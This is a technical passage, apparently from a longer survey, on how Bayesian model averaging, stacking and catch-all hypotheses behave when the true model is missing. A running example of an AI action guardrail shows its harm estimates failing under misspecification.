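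The argument from log odds does not rule out this failure, because it compares a fixed number of models without free parameters. Here each model is an average over many curves, and the experiments allow an unlimited number of variables. A mixture of curves that agree at the origin and disagree elsewhere has little spread at the origin and more away from it, so it can match the uneven noise better than any single curve on the list. The mixture then has a better log score than the best single distribution, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "hypercompression", and the posterior favours complex models as a result. But the average of those curves is a poor estimate of $y$, so the squared error is high.

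The evidence for this is experimental. A related proof from 2004 concerns a more artificial classification problem, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to establish whether real data show the same effect. In another of their experiments, which uses a single model with a large but finite number of variables, the posterior does recover, but only at a far larger sample size than a correct model would need. Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power below one so that each observation moves the posterior less. It is one of several generalised posteriors that Jewson reviews. For a guardrail, the conditions of a theorem about convergence to the closest model need checking before anyone relies even on that convergence.

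### The harm bound without C

The guardrail that uses the most pessimistic retained model, with the same cut-off of $\alpha = 0.004$, starts with both A and B in its set, so its bound is B's 10%. It drops B when B's posterior falls below 0.004, which requires log odds of $\ln(0.996/0.004) = 5.52$ in A's favour. At 0.078 nats per observation, this takes about 71 observations. The bound then falls to A's 0.1%, and the guardrail allows an action whose true probability of harm is 2%.

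The log odds vary a lot between trials. After 71 observations, their standard deviation is about 6 nats, and B is outside the set in slightly more than half of trials. In the 10% of trials where the first 22 outcomes are all normal, B is already outside the set by then. If a harm occurs just after the 71st observation on the average path, the posterior of B rises to 28%, B returns to the set, and the guardrail starts blocking again. But this correction weakens as data accumulate. After 500 observations, A leads by 39 nats on average, and it would take eight harms in a row to return B to the set. B eventually leaves the set permanently with probability one.

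The analyst could not detect this from the calculations. An analyst who assumed the list was complete would use the prior of 0.5 and the formula $1 - \alpha/P(M^*)$ to conclude that the bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 99.2%, when it is certain to fail in the long run.

Bengio and colleagues remark that when the true theory is missing, their consistency result for independent data can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the set of theories that have the smallest KL divergence from it. The posterior probability of this set then approaches one. The remark covers only the consistency result, not the harm bounds.

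It is instructive to make the same replacement in the proof of the harm bound. Let $M^\dagger$ be the unique closest model and $h^\dagger(x)$ its harm probability. As before, $\tilde M$ is the model with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and $\tilde h(x)$ is its harm probability. Once $M^\dagger$ has the highest posterior,

$$P(M^\dagger \mid D_n)\,\tilde h(x) \;\ge\; P(\tilde M \mid D_n)\,\tilde h(x) \;\ge\; P(M^\dagger \mid D_n)\,h^\dagger(x)$$

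and therefore $h^\dagger(x) \le \tilde h(x)$. Each step is valid, but the true harm probability $h^*(x)$ no longer appears. The result says that the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the closest model's. In the running example, this means that it is at least 0.1%, which is true and gives no protection. To reach the original conclusion we would also need $h^*(x) \le h^\dagger(x)$, meaning that the closest model does not understate the harm, and nothing about KL divergence ensures this. If several models tie for closest, the argument covers only the one that currently has the highest posterior, and as with the coin, that can change.

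The bound for dependent data does worse, because its proof relies on a lower limit for the true model's posterior, and that limit doesn't hold for the closest model, A. For the true model, the inverse posterior never rises on average. For A, it starts at 2, and after one observation it is 1.78 if the outcome is normal, 3.02 if it is a minor fault and 101 if it is a harm. Weighted by the true probabilities, the average is 3.86. If the theorem applied to A, then with $\delta = 0.05$ A's posterior would have at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.025. But a single harm among the first four actions is enough to push it below that, and the chance of at least one is 7.8%. Here the error is on the cautious side, because it leaves B with most of the posterior, but a model that correctly gave harm a high probability could lose its posterior weight in the same way.

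A model can be close to the truth in KL divergence and still be badly wrong about harm, because rare outcomes contribute little to the divergence. Suppose normal outcomes have a true probability of 90%, harms 1 in 10,000, and minor faults the rest. One model is right about normal outcomes but understates the probability of harm twentyfold. Another has the correct probability of harm but puts normal outcomes at 89%. The first has a divergence of 0.0002 nats and the second 0.0005, so the posterior will settle on the first, which is wrong about harm. If the data do not record harm at all, the divergence puts no limit on the error in a model's estimate of harm.

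### The posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem

The posterior can still have a meaning when every model on the list is false. Jewson considers the clearest account to be one that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker gave in 2016. They start from a question about how to spread weight over the models, and the posterior turns out to be the answer. For a list of models, the weights $q_1, \dots, q_K$ should minimise

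$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \bigl(-\ln P(D \mid M_k)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The first term is the average log score of the models, and it rewards weight on those that predicted the data well. The second term penalises moving away from the prior. To find the minimum, we can write out the KL divergence and combine the logarithms, which turns the whole expression into

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}\bigr) - \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(M_j)\,P(D \mid M_j)$$

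The second part does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ is the posterior. The derivation does not assume that any model is true.

In the running example, after one normal outcome, the value is 0.80 with all the weight on A and 0.231 with the weights kept at one half. The posterior weight of 0.56 on A gives the minimum, 0.223. According to Jewson, the reason for measuring distance from the prior by KL divergence is that updating on the data in two parts then gives the same result as updating on all of it at once.

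This answers the objection that the posterior is meaningless outside the M-closed case. Someone who accepts the two terms as the right measure of good weights has a reason to use the posterior, and Jewson makes its validity conditional on that acceptance. The analyst gets a compromise between the prior and the log score, which is much less than the posterior provides when the true model is on the list. A weight of 0.996 on A does not mean there is a 99.6% probability that A is true, or that its harm estimate is nearly right. Kleijn and van der Vaart's result also still applies, because the optimisation does not make credible intervals contain the right value as often as they should.

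The formula also shows why BMA collapses. Its first term averages the models' separate scores rather than scoring the mixture that the analyst will use for prediction. As data accumulate, the gap between A's total log score and B's grows without limit, while the penalty for moving all the weight to A never exceeds $\ln 2$. The solution therefore moves to A alone, even though a mixture would predict better. The formula also omits the guardrail's own losses, so weights that solve this problem perfectly can still lead the guardrail to the decision with the higher loss.

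## Weighting models by how well they predict

BMA's weights move past the best mixture of A and B because BMA scores each model separately. Stacking instead picks the weights that give the mixture itself the best score. David Wolpert introduced the method in 1992 and Leo Breiman developed it in 1996, both for point predictions, which are single numbers. Clyde and Iversen later brought it into Bayesian statistics, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. A guardrail needs Yao and colleagues' version because it has to estimate the probability of harm.

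### How stacking works

Stacking of predictive distributions has four steps:

1. Fit each model on the list to the data separately.
2. For each observation $y_i$, compute the probability that each model gives it after learning from all the other observations. This is the leave-one-out predictive density, $P(y_i \mid D_{-i}, M_k)$, where $D_{-i}$ is the data without $y_i$.
3. Choose non-negative weights that add up to one and give the mixture the highest average log probability over the observations.
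4. Predict new observations by mixing the models' predictions with those weights.

The third step is the formula

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, P(y_i \mid D_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Leaving out $y_i$ matters because a flexible model can adapt to any observation used to fit it, which would inflate its score for predicting that observation. Doing the second step exactly requires fitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight the parameter values that the fit produces. Values that gave $y_i$ a high probability get less weight, which approximates fitting the model without $y_i$. A few values can get enormous weights, so the method smooths the largest weights with a fitted curve. If the shape of that curve shows that the approximation is unreliable, the analyst refits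 the model without $y_i$. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores were poor estimates when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

The formula contains no prior probabilities for the models. Each model's parameter priors still affect its predictions, but usually much less than they affect its marginal likelihood. For example, widening a nearly flat prior hardly changes a model's leave-one-out predictions once there are enough data to estimate the parameter.

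Leave-one-out scores alone would not prevent the collapse onto one model. Pseudo-BMA replaces each model's marginal likelihood with the product of its leave-one-out densities. Models A and B have no free parameters, so leaving out an observation does not change their predictions, and pseudo-BMA gives them the same weights as BMA with equal priors. Stacking instead mixes the models' probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a model that does badly on most observations can still get weight by giving higher probability to the few that the others predict very badly.

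### The best mixture instead of the best model

For models without free parameters, the long-run targets of the two methods are

$$\text{BMA: } \min_k \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, M_k) \qquad\qquad \text{Stacking: } \min_w \mathrm{KL}\Bigl(p^* \,\Big\|\, \sum_k w_k M_k\Bigr)$$

A single model is a mixture with all the weight on one model, so in the limit of infinite data, stacking does at least as well as BMA on the log score. It does better whenever some mixture is closer to the truth than any single model.

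Yao and colleagues illustrate this with observations from a bell curve with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The list contains eight bell curves with the same variance and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none is true. The curve with mean 3 is the closest, at 0.08 nats from the truth, and BMA's weight on it approaches one as observations accumulate. Stacking splits the weight between the curves with means 3 and 4. We can work out that the best weights are about 0.62 and 0.38, respectively, which reduces the divergence to about 0.011 nats. The divergence cannot reach zero because the mixture is slightly wider than the true curve.

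The researchers simulated this problem 500 times and tested the predictions on 200 new observations. Stacking had a better average log score than BMA except at extremely small sample sizes. The mean of stacking's predictive distribution also had a smaller squared error as a point prediction than BMA's.

Stacking point predictions would not be enough here, because squared error compares only the averages. A mixture that puts weight 0.66 on a model with mean 1 and 0.34 on a model with mean 8 has the right average of 3.4, but gives very little probability to values near 3.4.

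Duplicate models also affect the two methods differently. With the sample size fixed at 15, Yao and colleagues kept adding copies of the curve with mean 4. Each copy had its own prior probability, so BMA put more weight on that curve and predicted worse. Stacking's predictions stayed the same apart from numerical noise, because copies don't expand the set of possible mixtures. In the running example, a list with eleven copies of A and one of B, all with equal priors, would give a BMA harm estimate of 0.93% before any data, and the guardrail would initially allow the action. An analyst can correct for this with priors that give less weight to similar models, but has to notice the similarity first.

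### Tests on regression models

The paper's next simulation compares seven methods on an outcome that depends weakly on each of 15 variables, which together account for four fifths of its variance. Sample sizes run from 5 to 200, and the researchers averaged each result over 100 repetitions with 200 test observations.

In the M-open version, each of the 15 models uses a single variable, so all of them are false. Stacking of predictive distributions did best for all but the smallest samples. BMA predicted better than choosing one model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew and BMA's weights concentrated on one model.

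In the M-closed version, the first model uses one variable, the second uses two, and so on, up to a true model with all 15. With large samples, stacking and most of the other methods put all their weight on the true model, but BMA did not, and it predicted much worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the wide priors on the coefficients, which penalise models with many variables. BMA is optimal on average over its priors, but it can still predict badly for a particular set of coefficients. Posterior consistency suggests that with enough data BMA would put its weight on the true model, so the failure probably reflects the limited sample size. A deployed system also has limited data, so it could fail in the same way even if its list includes the true model.

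An analyst could instead add the mixture to the list, treat its weights as unknown parameters, and fit everything together using Bayes's theorem. This would be easy for A and B, since the weight on A is the only unknown, but it is harder when the models have parameters of their own. Yao and colleagues tried it with three regression models and samples of 4 to 50 observations. The full mixture model took about 30 times as long to fit as stacking and predicted worse, because it was too complex for so little data.

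*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) applies a similar idea to the parameters within a model, by choosing the distribution over parameter values according to how well it predicts. One of its examples is a bell curve with unknown mean and a fixed variance of 1. If the data come from such a curve, the result is close to the usual posterior. If they don't, the distribution over the mean can stay wide, and the predictions can then match data that no single curve with variance 1 would fit.

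### Why held-out data can replace a belief model

Clyde and Iversen's justification for stacking starts from their view that models belong among the actions an analyst can choose. In *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, they treat the choice of weights as a decision problem. For point predictions, the action is to predict $a_w(D) = \sum_k w_k \hat y_k$, where $\hat y_k$ is model $M_k$'s prediction. The best weights minimise the expected loss

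$$\int \ell\bigl(\tilde y, a_w(D)\bigr)\, p(\tilde y \mid D)\, d\tilde y$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $p(\tilde y \mid D)$ is the distribution of the next observation. In the M-complete case, an analyst could use the belief model for this distribution. Without one, Clyde and Iversen reuse the data. Each observation takes a turn as the "next" one, and the action uses only the others:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(y_i, a_w(D_{-i})\bigr)$$

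Minimising this average gives the stacking weights for point predictions when the loss is squared error, and the formula that Yao and colleagues use when it is the log score. They describe the result as a projection of the belief model onto the weights, with the data used in place of a belief model that nobody has written down. Projecting C onto A and B therefore has the same target as stacking A and B on data from C, although projection requires the simulation and stacking requires observations.

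Le and Clarke proved that the replacement works in the limit. For squared error, absolute error and the log score, they show that

$$\int \ell\bigl(\tilde y, a_w(D)\bigr)\, p(\tilde y \mid D)\, d\tilde y \;-\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(y_i, a_w(D_{-i})\bigr) \;\to\; 0$$

in the sense that the expected square of the difference goes to zero. The main conditions are that the observations are independent, that the number of parameters is fixed, and that extreme outcomes are not too common. The proof inserts a third quantity between the two, the average loss when the predictor has seen all the data, including the observation it is predicting. An earlier result shows that this quantity approaches the expected loss. It also approaches the cross-validated loss, since removing one observation from a large data set hardly changes the predictor. Le and Clarke conclude that the stacking weights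 asymptotically minimise the posterior expected loss, which is what a Bayesian decision-maker wants to do.

They claim this only for M-complete problems, because a strictly M-open problem has no expected loss for the average to approach. The cross-validated loss can still be computed, but it only measures how well the weights would have done on the observations so far.

Zulj and colleagues also point out that Le and Clarke's convergence result holds under a distribution built from the listed models, not under the one that generates the data. In the running example, the theorem would therefore cover data from A or B, but not directly data from C. The cross-validated scores of A and B still converge to their expected scores under C, because these models have no parameters to estimate. Each score is a plain average over independent observations, so the law of large numbers applies. Models with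 parameters require results such as the oracle property that Zulj and colleagues prove for linear regression.

Le and Clarke also stacked predictions for two real data sets. They class the first, on the area burned in 517 forest fires, as M-complete, though nearly M-open, because an extremely complex model of a fire is at least conceivable. They class the second, on soil moisture, as M-open. For each data set, they fitted one model per explanatory variable and tested the combined model on data held back from fitting. It predicted soil moisture better than burned area, even though the theorem applies only to the fire data. The class of a problem determines whether a proof is available, but it doesn't seem to indicate much about how accurate the predictions will be.

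Simulations cannot test stacking on a strictly M-open problem, because the researchers always know the process that generated the data. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) acknowledges that its M-open experiment could also count as M-complete, but keeps the M-open label because stacking does not use an explicit belief model. In 50 repetitions, with nine candidate models and the true one left out, predictions were broadly comparable to those made with the true model included, but more variable.

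### Models written by a language model

An AI system that writes its own list of models would have little reason to think that the true one is on it. Large Language Bayes, a method that Justin Domke proposed in 2025, works this way. A language model reads a description of a problem and writes many candidate models as short programs. The method then fits each program to the data and combines the results by BMA. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced the BMA weights with stacking weights. (Domke is one of the authors.)

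They tested this on three tasks, predicting US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each task, a language model wrote 250 candidate programs from the description, without seeing the data. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that did not run, then fitted the rest on 20 counties and tested their predictions on 10 more. The table gives the log scores, where lower is better.

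| Task | Largest BMA weight | Stacking weights | Held-out log score, BMA | Held-out log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | 5.983 | 5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | 370.340 | 370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | 177.922 | 177.897 |

BMA put almost all of its weight on one program after only 20 observations. Stacking spread the weight, but only two programs received a meaningful share. In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that had all of BMA's weight.

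But stacking and BMA predicted about equally well. Stacking was slightly worse on hurricanes and slightly better on wildfires, and ten counties are too few to draw conclusions from such small differences. Bhide and colleagues think the benefit of stacking is in how its weights represent uncertainty, but they concede that their experiments don't show that the weights recover the true uncertainty. The experiment confirms that BMA can collapse on a list of this kind, but it gives no evidence that stacking would have led to better predictions or decisions.

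The researchers may have reduced the difference by adding a penalty that pulls the stacking weights towards the BMA weights, and by replacing the leave-one-out densities with approximate lower bounds. The flood scores also suggest that the programs with weight gave at least some of the observed losses almost no probability, since a total of 370 nats would be 37 per county. If every program on the list gives those losses almost no probability, changing the weights won't help much.

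### Stacking A and B

In the running example, the list contains A and B and the outcomes come from C. As the supervised trial grows, the stacking weight on A approaches the value that maximises

$$0.90 \ln(0.7 + 0.2w) + 0.08 \ln(0.2 - 0.101w) + 0.02 \ln(0.1 - 0.099w)$$

The three brackets are the mixture's probabilities of a normal outcome, a minor fault and a harm when A has weight $w$. The maximum is at about $w = 0.86$, which gives the same mixture as projecting C did. The harm estimate is therefore again 1.5%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

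Stacking needs enough data to reach that result. Suppose 100 actions produce 91 normal outcomes, 8 minor faults and one harm. Stacking then gives A a weight of 0.93, the harm estimate is 0.77%, and the guardrail allows the action. The analyst could instead choose the weights to minimize the guardrail's losses, which Clyde and Iversen's argument permits. Over these 100 actions, allowing everything would have produced a loss of 100 and blocking everything a loss of 99, so any weights that lead to blocking do better. The table shows how often each method would allow the action after a trial with outcomes from C.

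| Method | Allows after 100 outcomes | Allows after 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| BMA with equal priors | 78% of trials | Over 99% |
| Stacking with the log score | 35% | 6% |
| Stacking with the guardrail's losses | 13% | 0.5% |

With more data, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) performs worse and stacking performs better. Scoring the models by the guardrail's own losses works best here because those losses count each harm at its full severity, while the log score also rewards accuracy about minor faults, which don't matter for the decision.

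All three methods fail if the trial contains no harm. If 92% of outcomes are normal and 8% are minor faults, A predicts better than any mixture of A and B, so log-score stacking gives A all the weight. The harm estimate is then 0.1%, and the guardrail allows the action. Adding C to the list would not change this, because C gives normal outcomes the same probability as A and minor faults a lower one, and stacking would therefore give it no weight. The guardrail based on the most pessimistic retained model would have kept C and blocked the action.

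Aki Vehtari, one of Yao's co-authors, describes this weakness in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. Cross-validation treats past observations as draws from the future, which fails when the future will contain something the data lack. His example is a rare disease. After observing hundreds of healthy people and no patients, we still don't know how far its rate is from zero, and any estimate depends heavily on prior information. He would not trust stacking when all the observations are alike, and would insist on a stronger model of future data.

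In the running example, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst treats the weight on A as an unknown parameter, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible at the start, the estimate after the same harmless trial is 0.8% instead of 0.1%, which is still too low to block the action. A prior that favoured B more strongly would block it, but the analyst would have no basis in the trial for choosing that prior.

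More data cannot remove another limit. The mixture's probability of harm is a weighted average of the models' probabilities, so

$$\sum_k w_k h_k(x) \;\le\; \max_k h_k(x)$$

If every model on the list puts the probability of harm below 1%, the stacked estimate is below 1% whatever the weights are. If the analyst replaced B with a model that puts the probability of harm at 0.5%, the guardrail would allow the action after any trial, even one in which every action caused harm. Stacking can only correct the balance between models that overstate a danger and models that understate it, so the list needs at least one model that does not understate the danger.

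### What the weights justify

A model's stacking weight depends on what else is on the list and on how the models' errors offset one another, so a weight of 0.86 on A does not mean that A is probably true. Yao and colleagues used data on 3,020 households in Bangladesh to combine eight models of whether a household would switch from a well contaminated with arsenic to a safe one. Most of the weight went to a flexible model, but a simple one got 0.09 even though it is a special case of the flexible one. That would be strange as a statement of belief, but it makes sense for prediction. The flexible model predicted an implausible dip in switching at very short distances to a safe well, and adding the simple model flattened the dip slightly.

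With enough data, an analyst can claim that the mixture predicts new observations from the same source about as well as any fixed weighting of the listed models could. For a guardrail, "the same source" means the same kinds of action under the same conditions. The claim no longer holds if the AI system starts proposing kinds of action that did not occur in the trial, and it doesn't give the probability that any of the models is true.

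Fixed weights are a limitation even within one source. Model A might predict harm well for one kind of action and model B for another, but a single pair of weights must cover both. In a blog post with the same title as the paper *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (2018), co-author Andrew Gelman writes that cross-validation can be noisy and that one should be able to combine models more adaptively. Yao and others have since developed a version in which the weights vary with the situation. This leaves less data for estimating the weights for each kind of action, which makes the problem of unseen harms worse.

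Since the best available mixture may still be bad, Nold and colleagues recommend following stacking with posterior predictive checks. The analyst simulates new data sets from the fitted mixture and compares some feature of them, such as an average within a subgroup, with the same feature of the real data. For a guardrail, the feature could be the number of harms. If a trial of 100 actions caused two harms, the check would show that model A fits poorly, because A gives two or more harms a probability of only about 0.5%. A would pass if the trial caused none, since it gives that result a probability of 90%.

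## Reserving probability for hypotheses not yet stated

BMA and stacking both spread their weight over A and B and can't give any to C until someone writes C down. An analyst who suspects that a model is missing could hold back some probability for models that nobody has stated. Is this still Bayesian inference, and would it help a guardrail?

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, introduce the problem through the example of a food inspector who tests dishes for Salmonella. She assumes that each dish is infected with probability 1% if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five dishes she orders test positive. If she began with equal priors, Bayes's theorem now makes her 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only once in 3,125 visits, so she starts to wonder whether her test strips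 are contaminated. That hypothesis was not on her list, so its prior was zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis to the list, the statement that none of the listed models is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn define it as the set of all probability distributions over the data that no stated hypothesis covers. If the catch-all has prior probability $\varepsilon$ and the listed models share the rest, Bayes's theorem becomes

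$$P(M_k \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{j} P(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j) + \varepsilon\,P(D \mid \text{catch-all})}$$

The last term is difficult because the hypothesis that "something else is going on" doesn't give the data a definite probability, as each listed model does. Calculating one would require averaging over all the unstated distributions, and nobody has weights for them.

Suppose models A and B have priors of 49.5% each and the catch-all has 1%. After one normal outcome, the catch-all's posterior is between zero and 1.2%, depending on how well the unstated models predicted that outcome. After 100 outcomes, its posterior could be almost anything. Model A gives a particular sequence of 92 normal outcomes and 8 minor faults a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-13}$, so an unstated model that predicted the sequence exactly would take nearly all the posterior. The odds between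 A and B are still well defined because they don't depend on the catch-all, but the probability of either model is not.

### Adding a model after seeing the data

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their approach open-minded Bayesianism. It adds a second rule to Bayes's theorem for when someone states a new hypothesis. The rule keeps the probability ratios among the old hypotheses and leaves some probability for the new one.

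Wenmackers and Romeijn work out several ways to handle a catch-all hypothesis. The "vocal" version keeps the catch-all's prior and the probability it gives the data in every formula as unspecified symbols. The "silent" version drops the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses. When a new hypothesis arrives, the analyst gives it any posterior $p$ and multiplies the posteriors of the others by $1 - p$. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that this leaves too much freedom, since the old evidence need not influence the choice of $p$.

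Their hybrid version avoids this. The analyst sets a prior for the catch-all at the start but otherwise works only with the listed hypotheses. When a new hypothesis is added, its prior is taken from the catch-all's prior, and the analyst recalculates all the posteriors as if the new hypothesis had been listed from the beginning. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, add that the catch-all's prior must be a definite number. If it is only a symbol, it is unclear whether it limits how much prior probability new hypotheses can receive.

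Suppose the inspector had reserved 1% for the catch-all and now moves 0.1 percentage points of it to the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. Her five results have probability 1 under this hypothesis and 0.00032 under the careless kitchen, so contamination has a posterior probability of 86% among the stated hypotheses. The old evidence supports the new hypothesis, as Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted.

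The same procedure can correct a guardrail that underestimates harm. Suppose A and B have priors of 45% each, with 10% in reserve, and a trial produces 90 normal outcomes, 8 minor faults and 2 harms. If A and B are the only hypotheses, A has nearly all the posterior probability, the harm estimate is 0.10%, and the guardrail allows the action. If someone then proposes C and gives it a prior of 5% from the reserve, C's posterior is 89%, the harm estimate rises to 1.8%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

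Whether this method is still Bayesian depends partly on the definition. An orthodox Bayesian's later probabilities follow from the earlier ones and the data, but here they also depend on which hypotheses people have proposed. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that some Bayesians require consistency only while the list of hypotheses stays the same. A more practical concern is whether the method still leads to the truth.

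### How newcomers can prevent convergence

When a fixed list of models includes the true one, BMA's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide find that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once someone has stated the true hypothesis, provided that the number of new hypotheses is limited. The guarantee holds in that case because the list eventually stops changing. If new hypotheses can keep arriving forever, every version of open-minded Bayesianism that Wenmackers and Romeijn propose can fail to converge.

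The silent version fails easily. Suppose the true chance of a 1 is 90%, and the true hypothesis is on the list. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next outcome is certain to be a 0. If the analyst gives each new hypothesis a posterior of 20%, the predicted chance of a 0 rises to at least 20% infinitely often instead of settling at 10%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid version doesn't prevent this, even though all the newcomers together can get only the probability that the catch-all holds. In their example, the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the fair-coin hypothesis is on the list. Each newcomer is tailored to the past tosses, so it gives the whole sequence so far a probability of 1, and it makes a biased prediction for the next toss. The first newcomer gets half of the reserve $\varepsilon$, the second a quarter, and so on, so the reserve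 never runs out.

The priors of these newcomers shrink quickly, but the fair-coin hypothesis loses half its likelihood with every toss. If the other hypotheses give each toss a probability of one half, newcomer $i$ distorts the prediction whenever the number of tosses since the previous newcomer exceeds

$$1 + i + \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With a reserve of 1/4, the tenth newcomer has a prior of only 1/4,096, but after a wait of 14 tosses it has at least two thirds of the posterior. If it gives heads a probability of 90%, the overall prediction for heads is then at least 60%. The same happens with the eleventh newcomer after a slightly longer wait, and so on without end.

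The true hypothesis keeps its positive prior throughout. If the list of hypotheses were fixed, this would be enough for the guarantee to hold on all sequences of tosses except a set with total probability zero. Here the list depends on the data, and whichever sequence occurs, the added hypotheses make it one of the exceptions.

Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that real inquirers would not keep accepting new hypotheses for no reason, and would normally look for them only when the old ones fit badly. An automated system may be more likely to keep accepting new hypotheses. If it asked a language model for new programs whenever the current ones predicted badly, and showed the model the data, it could produce a long stream of hypotheses that fit the past perfectly. The language model in Bhide and colleagues' experiment wrote its 250 programs without seeing the data, so it could not tailor them.

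### Giving newcomers no credit for the past

The remedy that Sterkenburg and de Heide propose comes from research on online learning. They keep the hybrid version's reserve but change how a newcomer is judged on old data. Instead of its own likelihood, it gets the probability that the system itself gave to those data through its successive predictions:

$$P_\infty(D_t) = \prod_{s=0}^{t-1} P(y_{s+1} \mid D_s, \text{list at time } s)$$

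The newcomer therefore counts as having predicted the past exactly as well as the system did. Its posterior on arrival equals its prior among the stated hypotheses, and it can gain weight only by predicting new data well. Sterkenburg and de Heide call this the forward-looking version. Their theorem has these conditions:

- each observation has two possible outcomes;
- the list is finite at every time, and each hypothesis on it gives definite probabilities to all future data and has a positive prior;
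- the catch-all has a definite prior, and every newcomer's prior comes out of what is left of it;
- newcomers get the system's own record on past data, as above;
- someone states the true hypothesis after a finite time;
- a fixed rule, which the system need not know, determines for every possible history which hypotheses arrive and what priors they get.

Then, with probability one, the system's probabilities for the next outcome converge to the true ones. The outcome sequences for which convergence fails can depend on the rule in the last condition. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this is unavoidable, since even for an ordinary Bayesian these sequences depend on the other hypotheses and their priors. They conjecture that the result extends to predictions about the whole future. The theorem does not establish that the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches one.

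The reason it works is fairly simple. Because a newcomer inherits the system's record, adding it never changes the probability of past data. If the true hypothesis $M^*$ arrives at time $t$ with a prior of $p^*$, then for all later data $D'$

$$P_\infty(D' \mid D_t) \ge p^*\,P(D' \mid D_t, M^*)$$

whatever else joins the list afterwards. Taking logarithms gives the bound that BMA has on a fixed list. From its arrival onwards, the true hypothesis can beat the system's total log score by at most $\ln(1/p^*)$, which for C with its 5% is 3.0 nats. (This inequality doesn't depend on there being only two outcomes.)

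The drawback is that the old evidence no longer supports the new hypothesis. The inspector's contamination hypothesis starts at 0.1% despite the five positives, and she needs five more positive tests before it becomes more likely than not. In the guardrail example, C enters at 5.3% instead of 89%. The harm estimate is 0.20%, so the guardrail still allows the action even though two harms have already occurred. One more harm would raise the estimate to 1.3% and make the guardrail block the action.

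This can be a poor choice for a guardrail. If C comes from a simulation that engineers built before the trial, nobody could have tailored it to the outcomes, so ignoring its success on them wastes evidence about harm. If a program writes C after reading the outcomes, its success on them is much weaker evidence. A system could treat the two kinds of new hypothesis differently, but Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorem does not cover a mixture of the two rules.

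### What the reserve costs a guardrail

Until someone states the missing model, the guardrail has to decide what the catch-all implies about harm. The most cautious choice is to treat it as certain harm. Suppose A dominates the listed models and the catch-all has probability $\varepsilon$. The harm estimate is then

$$(1 - \varepsilon) \times 0.001 + \varepsilon$$

This exceeds the blocking threshold of 1/101 once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.9%. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1%, the guardrail blocks even an action to which the listed models assign zero probability of harm. Since the catch-all assigns the same probability of harm to every action, the guardrail then blocks all of them. More data do not help, because Bayes's theorem cannot update $\varepsilon$.

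With a smaller reserve of $\varepsilon$ = 0.5%, the estimate for the example's action is 0.6%, and the guardrail allows it even though the true probability is 2%. This is equivalent to using no catch-all and lowering the threshold from 0.99% to 0.49%. A reserve that treats all actions alike only makes the threshold stricter and doesn't help the guardrail distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

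The guardrail could also give the catch-all a lower harm probability $u$. The estimate becomes $(1 - \varepsilon) \times 0.001 + \varepsilon u$, and the table shows how large the reserve $\varepsilon$ can be before the guardrail blocks.

| Harm probability under the catch-all, $u$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ at which the guardrail allows the action |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.89% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9.0% |
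| 2% | 47% |

A small $\varepsilon$ is hard to defend by reflection alone, because the listed models are only a few points in the vast set of possible distributions. Wenmackers and Romeijn consider giving the catch-all a prior extremely close to one, and Shimony preferred not to give it a number. If $\varepsilon$ is near one, the listed models have little effect on the harm estimate, which is close to $u$.

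A track record is better support for a small $\varepsilon u$, which is roughly the rate of harm from causes that are not on the list. The guardrail requires this product to stay below about 0.9%. If 335 comparable actions went ahead without any harm, the analyst could rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Observing that many actions would probably have exposed the danger in the running example, since under C only about one in 870 sets of 335 actions would be free of harm. But a harm-free record supports a small $\varepsilon u$ only for the kinds of action it includes.

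For other actions, the analyst might argue for a small $u$ based on what the action can affect. A program that can only write to a temporary file on an isolated machine may be unable to cause serious harm under almost any model of what it will do. This kind of argument lets $u$ differ between actions, so the guardrail can allow some and block others. The argument in this example depends on the claim that the machine is isolated, which is also a hypothesis and can be wrong, but engineers can test that claim more directly than a claim about all unstated models.

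### Checking the list from outside

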